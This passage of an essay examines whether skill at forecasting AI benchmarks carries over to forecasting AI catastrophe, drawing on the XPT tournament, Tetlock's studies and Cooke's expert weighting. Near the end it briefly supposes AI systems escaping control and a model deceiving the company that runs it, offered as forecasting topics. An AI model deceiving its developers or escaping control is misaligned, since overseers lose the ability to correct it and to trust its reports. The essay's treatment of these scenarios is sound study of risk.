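So the evidence from the four questions supports a factor of perhaps 2 to 4. The factor could be higher than 4, because the Olympiad result owed a good deal to reinforcement learning and to longer computation at the time of use, which mattered less for the earlier benchmark results. If we count the Olympiad result as independent evidence and the three benchmark results as a single piece of evidence, the factor is about 11. That seems too high, since the Olympiad systems were also language models.

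How accurate a group looks also depends on which questions are counted. Two other resolved XPT questions concerned climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore reflect an optimism that specialists in many fields have about their own subject. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

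### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from a successful prediction than from a fact its author already knew. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argued that it usually does, and his argument is the best available for trusting people with good records.

He asks the reader to imagine someone who watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, writes down the results, and then predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Nobody would give that prediction much more than an even chance. He then describes a second person, who writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people become almost certain that the 100th will be right too. The evidence about the coin is the same in both cases, but the second person has almost certainly found some way of predicting the tosses,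 while the first has given no sign of one.

Maher turns this into a calculation by assuming that a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than chance. Let r be the probability that it is reliable. After n correct predictions of a fair coin, r rises to

r / (r + (1 − r) × 2^−n)

and the probability that the next prediction is right is r + (1 − r) / 2. Suppose r starts at one in a million. Twenty correct calls bring it to about one half, and after 99 the remaining doubt is negligible. The person who copied down the tosses would have had a perfect sheet with or without a method, so r stays at one in a million.

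Maher thinks scientists reason like this, and gives Mendeleyev as an example. In 1871 Mendeleyev found gaps in his table of 62 elements and described three undiscovered elements that would fill them. Other chemists were sceptical until one of the three was discovered a few years later, and then another. The Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third. If all that counted was how many facts the table fitted, two more elements on top of 62 would hardly have changed anyone's mind. The discoveries changed chemists' opinion of his method of looking for patterns in the elements' properties.

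This favors people who predicted rapid AI progress over those who explained it afterwards. But a bold forecast about AI rarely has the features that make the coin case so persuasive. The subject had 99 separate chances to fail, and we know how often a guesser would succeed. She had to call every toss, and the experimenter chose her before seeing how she did.

Suppose instead that the coin has two heads or two tails, nobody knows which, and the subject says "heads" 99 times. If she is right every time, she has made only one correct guess, and the Bayes factor in favour of her having a reliable method is 2 instead of 2^99. A person who correctly predicts that AI will do better than expected on every benchmark is closer to this case than to Maher's.

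Maher also says his argument can fail unless certain conditions hold. One is that people with reliable methods are at least as willing to make predictions as people who are guessing. If guessers are more willing, making a prediction at all counts against a person, and a correct result may not make up for it. Maher takes the boldness of Mendeleyev's prediction as a sign of confidence in his method, and that confidence as evidence for the method, or at least not as evidence against it. Two management researchers later found a setting in which boldness is a bad sign.

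### When a hit signals poor judgement

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor forecasting ability, meaning low average accuracy over many forecasts. In their model, extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to a promising sign predict extreme outcomes often. Most of those predictions fail, but these forecasters make so many that they also account for many of the successes.

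Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the sales of new products follow a bell curve, and call a product a hit if its sales are more than two standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in 44 products. Each forecaster sees an estimate equal to a product's true sales plus a random error that varies as much as the sales do. Half the variation in the estimate is error, so the best forecast is halfway between the estimate and the average. A careful forecaster makes that forecast, while an overreactor uses the estimate itself. The overreactor correctly predicts about 64 percent of all hits, and the careful forecaster about 6 percent. But only 18 percent of the overreactor's predicted hits become hits, and the overreactor's average squared error over all products is twice the careful forecaster's. Someone who knows only that one of the two predicted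 a particular hit should put the odds at about ten to one that it was the overreactor.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea with two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters. Denrell (2013) writes in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that observers in the laboratory remembered the people whose wild bets succeeded, but those people were on average the worst predictors. He adds that personality seemed to lead them to make such bets.

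*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes Denrell and Fang's test of professional forecasters. The data came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which twice a year asked around 50 economists to forecast measures such as growth, inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted one as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others.

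The economist Sung Won Sohn came first in the final survey period. He had visited a clothing company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that there must be more money around than other forecasters thought. His forecast of high inflation was correct, but in the previous two periods he had finished 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Three years of forecasts by 50 people is a fairly small sample, and anyone who keeps predicting great economic shocks will score badly in a period without them. Keohane's article is open to a similar objection. It sets the economist Nouriel Roubini's famous warning of the 2008 crisis against several later misses, such as his forecast that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 in 2009, when it ended the year above 1,115. But Keohane does not count all of Roubini's forecasts, so these conspicuous failures, like the conspicuous success,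 may not represent his overall record.

There is also evidence that people have some reason to admire boldness. McKenzie and Amin (2002) asked 105 students to imagine two classmates who claimed they could predict the future. One made a bold prediction about the next person to enter the room and was wrong, while the other made a timid prediction and was right. McKenzie and Amin concluded that people pay attention to how rare the predicted event is, and that a Bayesian account can justify this. In AI, for example, someone who said in 2021 that AI would win mathematical Olympiad gold in 2024 was wrong, because it reached only silver standard that year. That prediction is still much better evidence of insight than a correct prediction that AI would get better at mathematics.

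### When the warning does not apply

How far Denrell and Fang's result applies to AI forecasters depends mostly on why some of them made bold forecasts. In the invented example, everyone had equally good information. A forecaster whose sign contained half as much error, and who weighted it correctly, would foresee about 40 percent of the hits and have by far the smallest average error. If forecasters like her were as common as overreactors, a hit would still come from an overreactor 1.6 times as often as from one of them. If they were twice as common as overreactors, a hit would more often come from one of them.

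The advocates of scaling had a better basis for their predictions than a visit to a jeans factory. They extrapolated curves that had held over many orders of magnitude, and they published their reasons. Taking all the available information into account, as Denrell and Fang recommend, would have meant taking those curves seriously. Denrell's claim that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence goes too far if he means it to cover cases like this one, because an onlooker can read a forecaster's reasons as well as count the correct predictions.

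The warning also matters much less when someone has graded every forecast a person made, because a reader can then use the person's average score instead of guessing it from one striking success. Denrell calls Nate Silver a good predictor because Silver called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 presidential election and was not going against the consensus. Among the people in the previous section, Cotra comes closest to having a fully graded record, through her registered forecasts.

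Stated probabilities also help because they show how confident a forecaster was. The *Journal*'s economists gave single figures, which couldn't show whether an economist was sure of high inflation or thought it barely possible. Yudkowsky gave a probability of 16 percent, which was not an extreme call in Denrell and Fang's sense. Because of that, it would be unfair to treat him as a reckless forecaster who got lucky, and wrong to treat him as a prophet.

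Even when forecasters give probabilities, judging them only on the occasions when something dramatic happened distorts the comparison. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that this practice can discredit the most skilful forecast. A forecaster who gives 2.3 percent to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so the superforecasters' 2.3 percent for Olympiad gold does not by itself show that they forecast badly, even though it looks terrible now. People who know they will be judged only after disasters also have a reason to exaggerate, because they can build a reputation on a correct warning without being penalised for false ones.

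*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability stated and checking how often the events in each group occurred. A fair test of the superforecasters would therefore cover every event to which they gave about 2 percent, including those that never made the news. Their four AI forecasts would still look poor, since all four events happened and the superforecasters had given them an average probability of under 10 percent. With a common cause, though, the four misses are closer to one bad miss than to four separate ones.

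### The forecasters nobody hears about

During the 2010 football World Cup, an octopus called Paul correctly picked the winners of eight matches in a row. Gardner, in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, points out that the odds of doing this by guessing are 1 in 256, and that millions of people were making predictions about the tournament. Some of them were bound to finish with perfect records by chance, and a pundit who did so would have been treated as an expert.

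A perfect record is still some evidence of skill if a few of the pundits are skilled. Suppose there are 1,000 pundits, of whom 10 can pick the winner 70 percent of the time and 990 are guessing. On average, about 3.9 of the guessers and 0.6 of the skilled pundits will get all eight matches right. A pundit with a perfect record therefore has a 13 percent chance of being skilled, up from 1 percent before the tournament, but the odds are still nearly seven to one that he was guessing.

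How serious this selection problem is for AI depends on how many people were making comparable forecasts. The XPT avoids it in its choice of people, because the organisers recruited the participants before anyone knew the answers. Yudkowsky and Christiano also avoid it on the Olympiad question. Kokotajlo's 2021 story is harder to judge, since it became widely admired only as its predictions came true. But very few people wrote a detailed year-by-year account of AI's near future in 2021, so his was not picked from thousands. Luck is a much better explanation for someone who became known for one remark about AI, made in a year when thousands of people were making remarks about it.

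Statisticians allow for luck by shrinkage, which means moving a person's observed score part of the way toward the average for people like them. Suppose forecasters' long-run Brier scores centre on 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that luck makes the score on a single question vary with a standard deviation of 0.20. The best estimate of someone's long-run score is then

estimate = 0.20 + w × (observed score − 0.20), where w = 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.20² / n)

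and n is the number of independent questions. A forecaster who averages an excellent 0.10 over four questions has a w of only 0.08, so her estimated long-run score is 0.19, barely better than average. If she keeps up the same average over 40 questions, w rises to 0.47 and the estimate improves to 0.15.

That holds only if the 40 questions are independent. If luck on any two of them has a correlation of 0.2, they carry as much information as 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 4.5, independent questions, and her estimate goes back to 0.19. At that correlation, no number of questions can carry more information than five independent ones, so grading the same people on more AI benchmarks would add little. Questions that a general expectation of fast progress doesn't help answer, such as how a government will respond to an accident, would separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones much sooner.

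## When forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of question

A forecaster's record on AI progress may include enough independent questions to rule out luck, but her skill may still be limited to questions of that kind. A doctor who is excellent at predicting how patients will recover may be no better than his neighbours at predicting elections. The argument's third premise is that skill at forecasting AI extends to forecasting catastrophe, and most of the useful evidence on whether skill transfers between subjects comes from fields other than AI.

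### General skill, specific skill and luck

A simple model treats a person's accuracy as a sum:

accuracy on a question = general skill + skill specific to that kind of question + luck

General skill covers habits that help with any forecast, such as checking how often similar events have happened before. Specific skill might be knowing how laboratories train language models, or how a particular parliament works. Luck averages out over many independent questions, leaving general and specific skill.

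Now suppose that people's specific skills at two kinds of question are unrelated, and that long-run accuracy varies equally from person to person on both. The correlation between the two is then the share of that variation which comes from general skill. If the share is a fifth, the correlation is 0.2. A forecaster who is one standard deviation better than average at benchmark questions will, on average, owe 0.2 of a standard deviation to general skill and 0.8 to her knowledge of benchmarks. She can take only the 0.2 with her to questions about catastrophe, so

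expected advantage on the second kind = correlation × advantage on the first kind

If skill follows a bell curve, a forecaster one standard deviation better than average on the first kind of question can expect the following on the second.

| Correlation | Expected advantage (standard deviations) | Chance of being better than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 58% |
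| 0 | 0 | 50% |

A forecaster's record must be adjusted for luck before this calculation. The forecaster in the previous section who averaged a Brier score of 0.10 over 40 independent questions had an estimated long-run score of 0.15, about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average of 0.20. With a correlation of 0.2 between skill on the two kinds of question, her expected score on the other kind is 0.19. If much of the same luck affected all 40 questions, as it does with AI benchmarks, her expected score is 0.198, which is too close to the average to distinguish her from an average forecaster.

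The correlation can even be negative. A person who expects every technology to advance quickly will do well on benchmark questions when progress is fast. The same expectation will make her forecasts less accurate where progress is slow, as it did for the XPT's domain experts on hydrogen and carbon capture.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence for general skill comes from a five-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The winning team, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, asked thousands of ordinary volunteers to put probabilities on world events, then picked out the most accurate as the first superforecasters. Colson and Cooke (2017) observe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that this amounted to giving 98 percent of the participants a weight of zero.

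Skill proved fairly stable from year to year. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65, and report that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept that rank a year later. Luck affects both years' scores, so the underlying skill must be more stable than 0.65 suggests. But some of the superforecasters' lasting success may have come from how they worked. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the researchers' finding that the best forecasters benefited from training in probability and from collaborative teams. These forecasters also scored higher on intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and spent more time deliberating and updating.

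Intelligence and open-mindedness sound like general skills, but political knowledge is specific to the questions the tournament asked. Those questions covered many countries and subjects, which is good evidence that skill carries over from one subject to another. They were much more alike in form, since most had a deadline within a year or so and an answer anyone could look up. The figure of 0.65 therefore applies to the same people answering more questions of the same form. If underlying skill at two kinds of question correlated at only 0.2, an advantage of one standard deviation in this year's scores on one kind would predict an advantage of about 0.13 standard deviations (0.65 × 0.2) in next year's scores on the other.

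### Test questions that resemble the target

Engineers and governments often need an estimate of something that nobody can measure, such as how poisonous a new substance is to people. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed what is now called the classical model, a way of weighting the experts who supply such estimates. As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, the experts answer the questions of interest along with about ten test questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure that they think the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

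If an expert judges her own uncertainty correctly, about one true value in ten will fall outside her range. She would miss three or more out of ten by bad luck 7 percent of the time, and five or more 0.2 percent of the time. The model turns such probabilities into a score for statistical accuracy, then multiplies it by a score for information, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

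In one application, nine experts estimated how much harm invasive species carried by ships had done to the Great Lakes. The test questions were about 2006, for example how many pounds of fish the commercial fleet had landed, and official reports later supplied the answers. The target questions were about the same quantities in 2025, and about what they would have been if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened. All nine experts had strong credentials, but their scores for statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and the model used only two of them. Asking the experts to rate one another would not have been a good substitute. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which such ratings tracked experience and publications but not performance.

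Colson and Cooke tested whether a good score on some test questions predicts a good score on others. They took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, set the weights using 80 percent of each study's test questions, and scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20 percent, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. Experts differed much more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts really were better than others.

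Earlier checks had given mixed results. One researcher found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two others found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40. Those checks removed one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke argue that this biases the results against performance weights, because leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly. The objection is sound, though Cooke was defending his own method. The advantage that he and his colleagues found also comes entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, the average score for statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Giving up some statistical accuracy for narrower ranges is a good trade for someone managing a fishery, but it is less attractive when the worst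 outcome lies at the edge of the range.

These studies show that skill persists from one test question to another in the same set. They can't show that it extends to the target questions, because the answers to those are rarely observed. Cooke's method therefore requires test questions to come from the experts' own field and be closely related to the target. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are no use. Experts do no better on them than other people, and an expert's score on them does not predict how well she answers questions in her field (the correlation in the model above is close to zero).

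The rule leaves open how similar the questions must be. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gives a reason to be strict. In a study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions, and Nane and Cooke recorded how far up each expert's range the true answer fell. Differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation, and differences between experts explained less than 2 percent. The experts may still have differed in skill, because the measure misses anyone whose overestimates and underestimates cancel out. But a question that led one expert to guess too low usually led the others to guess too low as well, so picking the best forecaster offers limited protection against a question that misleads the whole field.

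### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock's earlier research found that political experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields at forecasting one to five years ahead. In 1988 and 1997 he also asked some of them to forecast further ahead, and the last outcomes were known only in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The forecasters gave the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. The study counted forecasters as experts on a subject if they had worked on it professionally.

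On nuclear weapons, the experts' average Brier score was 0.034 and the non-experts' was 0.057. When experts gave a country a better than even chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts, so their better score did not come simply from predicting new nuclear states more often. Over 10 and 25 years, the experts comfortably beat a formula that was given the number of countries that would get nuclear weapons but not which ones. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. For forecasts further into the future, accuracy also fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

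This is a small study, as Tetlock and colleagues stress. The nuclear forecasts came from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The statistical test compares the groups on 126 combinations of country and period, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the experts' lead depends heavily on those three. Still, the results show that expertise can help over 25 years, and that expertise in a neighbouring part of world politics does not guarantee the same benefit.

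The 1997 participants also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and their answers are the closest parallel in this literature to the step from AI progress to AI catastrophe. A forecast of which countries will get the bomb, like a forecast of AI capabilities, is about the spread of a dangerous capability, while a forecast of nuclear war is about disaster. Among these 34 people, seeing a high risk of proliferation was almost unrelated to seeing a high risk of nuclear war, with a correlation between −0.07 and 0.15 depending on the period. Participants who believed nuclear deterrence was fragile tended to give higher probabilities of war.

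The proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear use within 25 years at 11 percent on average, and the others put it at 18 percent. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the experts scored better, but the Bayes factor in their favour is only 0.89 / 0.82, or about 1.09. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the others. For the next hundred years, the groups gave 40 and 42 percent, so giving the better proliferation forecasters more weight would have made almost no difference to the century-long forecast.

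### A benchmark and a catastrophe compared

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for his studies of firefighters whose quick decisions were usually good. They agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues from prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

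Their conditions concern intuition, and a forecaster who reasons carefully from evidence may do well even where the conditions aren't met. Proliferation experts beat the non-experts even though they had seen few countries acquire nuclear weapons. But the conditions help show how much the two kinds of AI forecast differ.

| Feature | Benchmark forecast | Catastrophe forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Time span | Usually one to three years | A decade, or until 2100 |
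| Available trend | Past scores, computing power, training loss | No series of past catastrophes to extend |
| Feedback | A public score on a known date | None in time to learn from it |
| How often such events occur | New records every few months | Never so far |
| Dependence on people's response | Mainly on whether companies keep investing | On how companies, governments and the public react to danger |

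The long time span is probably the least serious of these differences. Where the experts in Tetlock's study had an advantage, they still had it when forecasting 25 years ahead, so someone who understands what drives AI capabilities may well be able to predict them further ahead than others can.

The lack of a trend to extrapolate is a bigger problem. Scaling proponents owe much of their success to taking smooth curves seriously, and that skill applies only where there is a curve. Nobody has a curve showing how often highly capable AI systems escape control.

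Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a partial substitute for feedback in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They would divide elite forecasters into teams and score each team on how well it predicts another team's median forecast, so scores would be available within days. In short-range tests, people who were good at this also tended to predict events accurately. But two teams with the same blind spot would both score very well, and shared blind spots are a serious worry on questions without precedent.

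Rare events pose another problem because most tournaments do not test whether people can tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance. Tetlock's forecasters in 1988 and 1997 had to give probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. Much of the dispute between AI sceptics and people who worry about AI is about probabilities between 0 and 10 percent. Karger and colleagues recommend letting forecasters practise on probabilities below 1 percent in simulated worlds, where rare events can happen often enough to score the forecasts.

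Perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that skill at forecasting AI capabilities carries over to AI risk is that risk depends on how people respond. Colson and Cooke warn that where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, there may be no predictive expertise to find. A warning about AI can also change the outcome, which a benchmark forecast seldom does. If a forecaster correctly sees a 30 percent risk and governments act on her warning, the risk falls, and her forecast will look like a false alarm.

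Skill at forecasting benchmark results should carry over reasonably well to the arrival probability, which shares their causes and some of their trends, and much less well to conditional risk. Good habits with probabilities should help with both, and one of them, adjusting a forecast for the length of the period, can be tested today. A person who sees a 1 percent risk every year, independent of the years before, should put the risk over a century at 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. Tetlock and colleagues found that people usually raised their forecasts too little as the period grew longer, and that the proliferation experts came closest to the formula. Anyone can ask an AI forecaster for a ten-year and a fifty-year probability and check whether the two are consistent. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but inconsistent ones reveal a mistake before the outcome is known.

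By Cooke's rule, questions about the graded disasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook would test catastrophe forecasters better than questions about mathematics benchmarks do. So would questions about how well people keep control of today's AI systems, such as whether a company will notice that one of its models has been deceiving it, and how long the company will take to fix the problem.

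## Whether accurate forecasters hold a particular view of catastrophe

Nobody can score catastrophe forecasts yet, but we can ask the forecasters with the best scores on other questions what they believe about catastrophe. If nearly all of them were worried about AI, or nearly all were calm, an outsider would have some reason to move toward their view.

### The tournament and its first 38 answers

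The XPT is the best source of evidence on this question because the same people forecast both near-term events and catastrophes. Hadshar reports that its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables contain answers from 88 superforecasters, so she must have swapped the two figures.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts, then refined them with teammates and wrote out their reasons. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree. Neither group changed the other's views much. One participant recalled his team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had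 forgotten the question.

For AI, the organisers asked about extinction and about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 percent, and the median AI expert at 12 percent. The experts were unrepresentative of their professions. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One reader suspects that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas and therefore to taking extinction seriously.

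By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of the educated public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions could reveal large differences in accuracy.

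The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The median of all the participants' forecasts scored about one standard deviation better than a typical individual. It still did not beat the trend rule, but a reader would have done better using the median than following most individual participants.

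The institute then sorted the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's forecasts of the risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On this evidence, the more accurate participants were about as worried as the others.

### How much a correlation near zero rules out

In a sample of 169 people, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1 / √169, or 0.077, so an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15.

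That is the range for the correlation with people's scores, and scores are an imperfect measure of skill. Luck in the scores weakens the correlation we observe:

observed correlation = correlation with true skill × √w

where w is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. It is the same w as in the earlier formula for shrinking a forecaster's score toward the average. With the spreads assumed there, 38 independent questions give a w of 0.46, so an observed correlation of 0.15 could reflect a true one of 0.22. If luck on any two questions had a correlation of 0.2, w would fall to about 0.09 and the true correlation could be almost 0.5. The XPT's questions ranged over several subjects, so the first figure is probably nearer the mark.

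If one standard deviation in people's catastrophe forecasts is a factor of ten, then with a correlation of 0.22, a forecaster whose skill is one standard deviation above average would typically give a risk about 1.7 times higher than average, or lower by the same factor if the correlation is negative. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 3. For comparison, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction was 8 times the superforecasters'. The XPT result therefore counts against a strong link between forecasting skill and either high or low risk estimates, but it would not reveal a modest one.

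The risk forecasts are noisy too. In a related survey of the public, people who gave extinction risks as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. If it did affect them, some of their disagreement about catastrophe comes from how they expressed small probabilities, and no measure of skill will correlate well with that part.

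A more serious limitation is that most of the 38 questions were not about AI. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions discussed earlier and worse on hydrogen and carbon capture, and such differences can cancel out in an overall score. The score may also have favored participants who gave low risks for AI. People who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and disease, and in a period without nuclear war, anyone who calls every disaster very unlikely scores well. The correlation could be near zero because this effect offset an opposite one from the AI questions.

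The more relevant test would compare accuracy on the AI questions alone with forecasts of AI catastrophe, separately within each group. The experts were both more accurate on AI and more worried about it than the other group. But this compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways, and the four AI questions provide little more evidence than one would.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding that may explain the missing correlation better than any of this. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. People who give similar near-term forecasts get similar near-term scores, whichever of them is right about catastrophe. Even where participants' near-term risk forecasts differed, their scores could hardly differ. The median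 AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 percent, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01 percent, but if none occurs by then, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by a Bayes factor of only 0.9999 / 0.9965, or 1.003.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. That may be so, but a more charitable explanation also fits the pattern. Someone who expects the danger to come from AI far more capable than today's has no reason to forecast anything unusual for the next two years.

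The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and one of them separates the groups more sharply than any of the four AI results so far. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does, the Bayes factor will favour the experts by 9, and if not, it will favour the superforecasters by about 1.09. But the question is only about whether such AI arrives, and its arrival would not settle the groups' disagreement about extinction risk. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming such AI arrives by 2070, and the median was 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts.

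### Predicting other people's predictions

Another measure of forecasting ability in the tournament did correlate with views on catastrophe. For questions that resolve after 2030, the organisers used a version of reciprocal scoring, a method Karger and colleagues had proposed, in which people earn points for predicting other participants' forecasts. In both groups, the participants who predicted these best gave lower risks of catastrophe. The table compares the median forecasts of the top fifth with those of everyone in the same group.

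| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters (88) | Top fifth (16) | All AI experts (about 30) | Top fifth (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The experts' extinction figure falls by a factor of more than 12, but the lower figure is the median of five people. Hadshar says the result would justify giving more weight to the low forecasts if reciprocal scores track accuracy over decades, but that there isn't enough evidence to know whether they do. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

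There is also reason to expect the pattern even if the calm participants know nothing special about AI, because people tend to assume that others think somewhat as they do. Suppose the true median is 3 percent, and everyone guesses a figure halfway between that and their own forecast on a logarithmic scale. A participant whose own forecast is 30 percent will guess 9.5 percent and miss by 6.5 percentage points. One whose forecast is 0.3 percent, equally far below the median on that scale, will guess 0.95 percent and miss by about 2 points. A scoring rule that counts percentage points would penalise the worried participant more for the same mistake. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts of it.

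If skill at predicting other participants were a good substitute for accuracy, we would expect the participants who were most accurate on the 38 questions to also lean toward low risk, but they did not. This is some evidence against reciprocal scoring, though 38 noisy questions are too few to refute it.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Most XPT participants underestimated AI progress. A survey about progress during 2025 drew nearly the opposite crowd. Adam Binksmith's site AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, collected the answers between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they reached the 421 respondents mainly through social media, a mailing list and their own networks. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, meaning AI that does every cognitive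 task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that its overall effect would be extremely bad for humanity.

The research organisation Epoch AI published the outcomes.

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Latest figure given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (an engineer's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
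| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after December) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | About 0.6% |

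The benchmark forecasts were good, except on Cybench, though the near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24 percent on FrontierMath. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of December 2024, a year before the date it was for. People who answered afterwards forecast too high a score, and the two errors roughly cancelled. On Cybench, many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

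Forecasts of what AI would do in the world were worse. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because of the same outdated starting figure that may have misled Cotra. With the corrected figure, the median respondent's growth rate would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. Respondents were also overconfident. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, but only 58 percent of the revenue ranges did.

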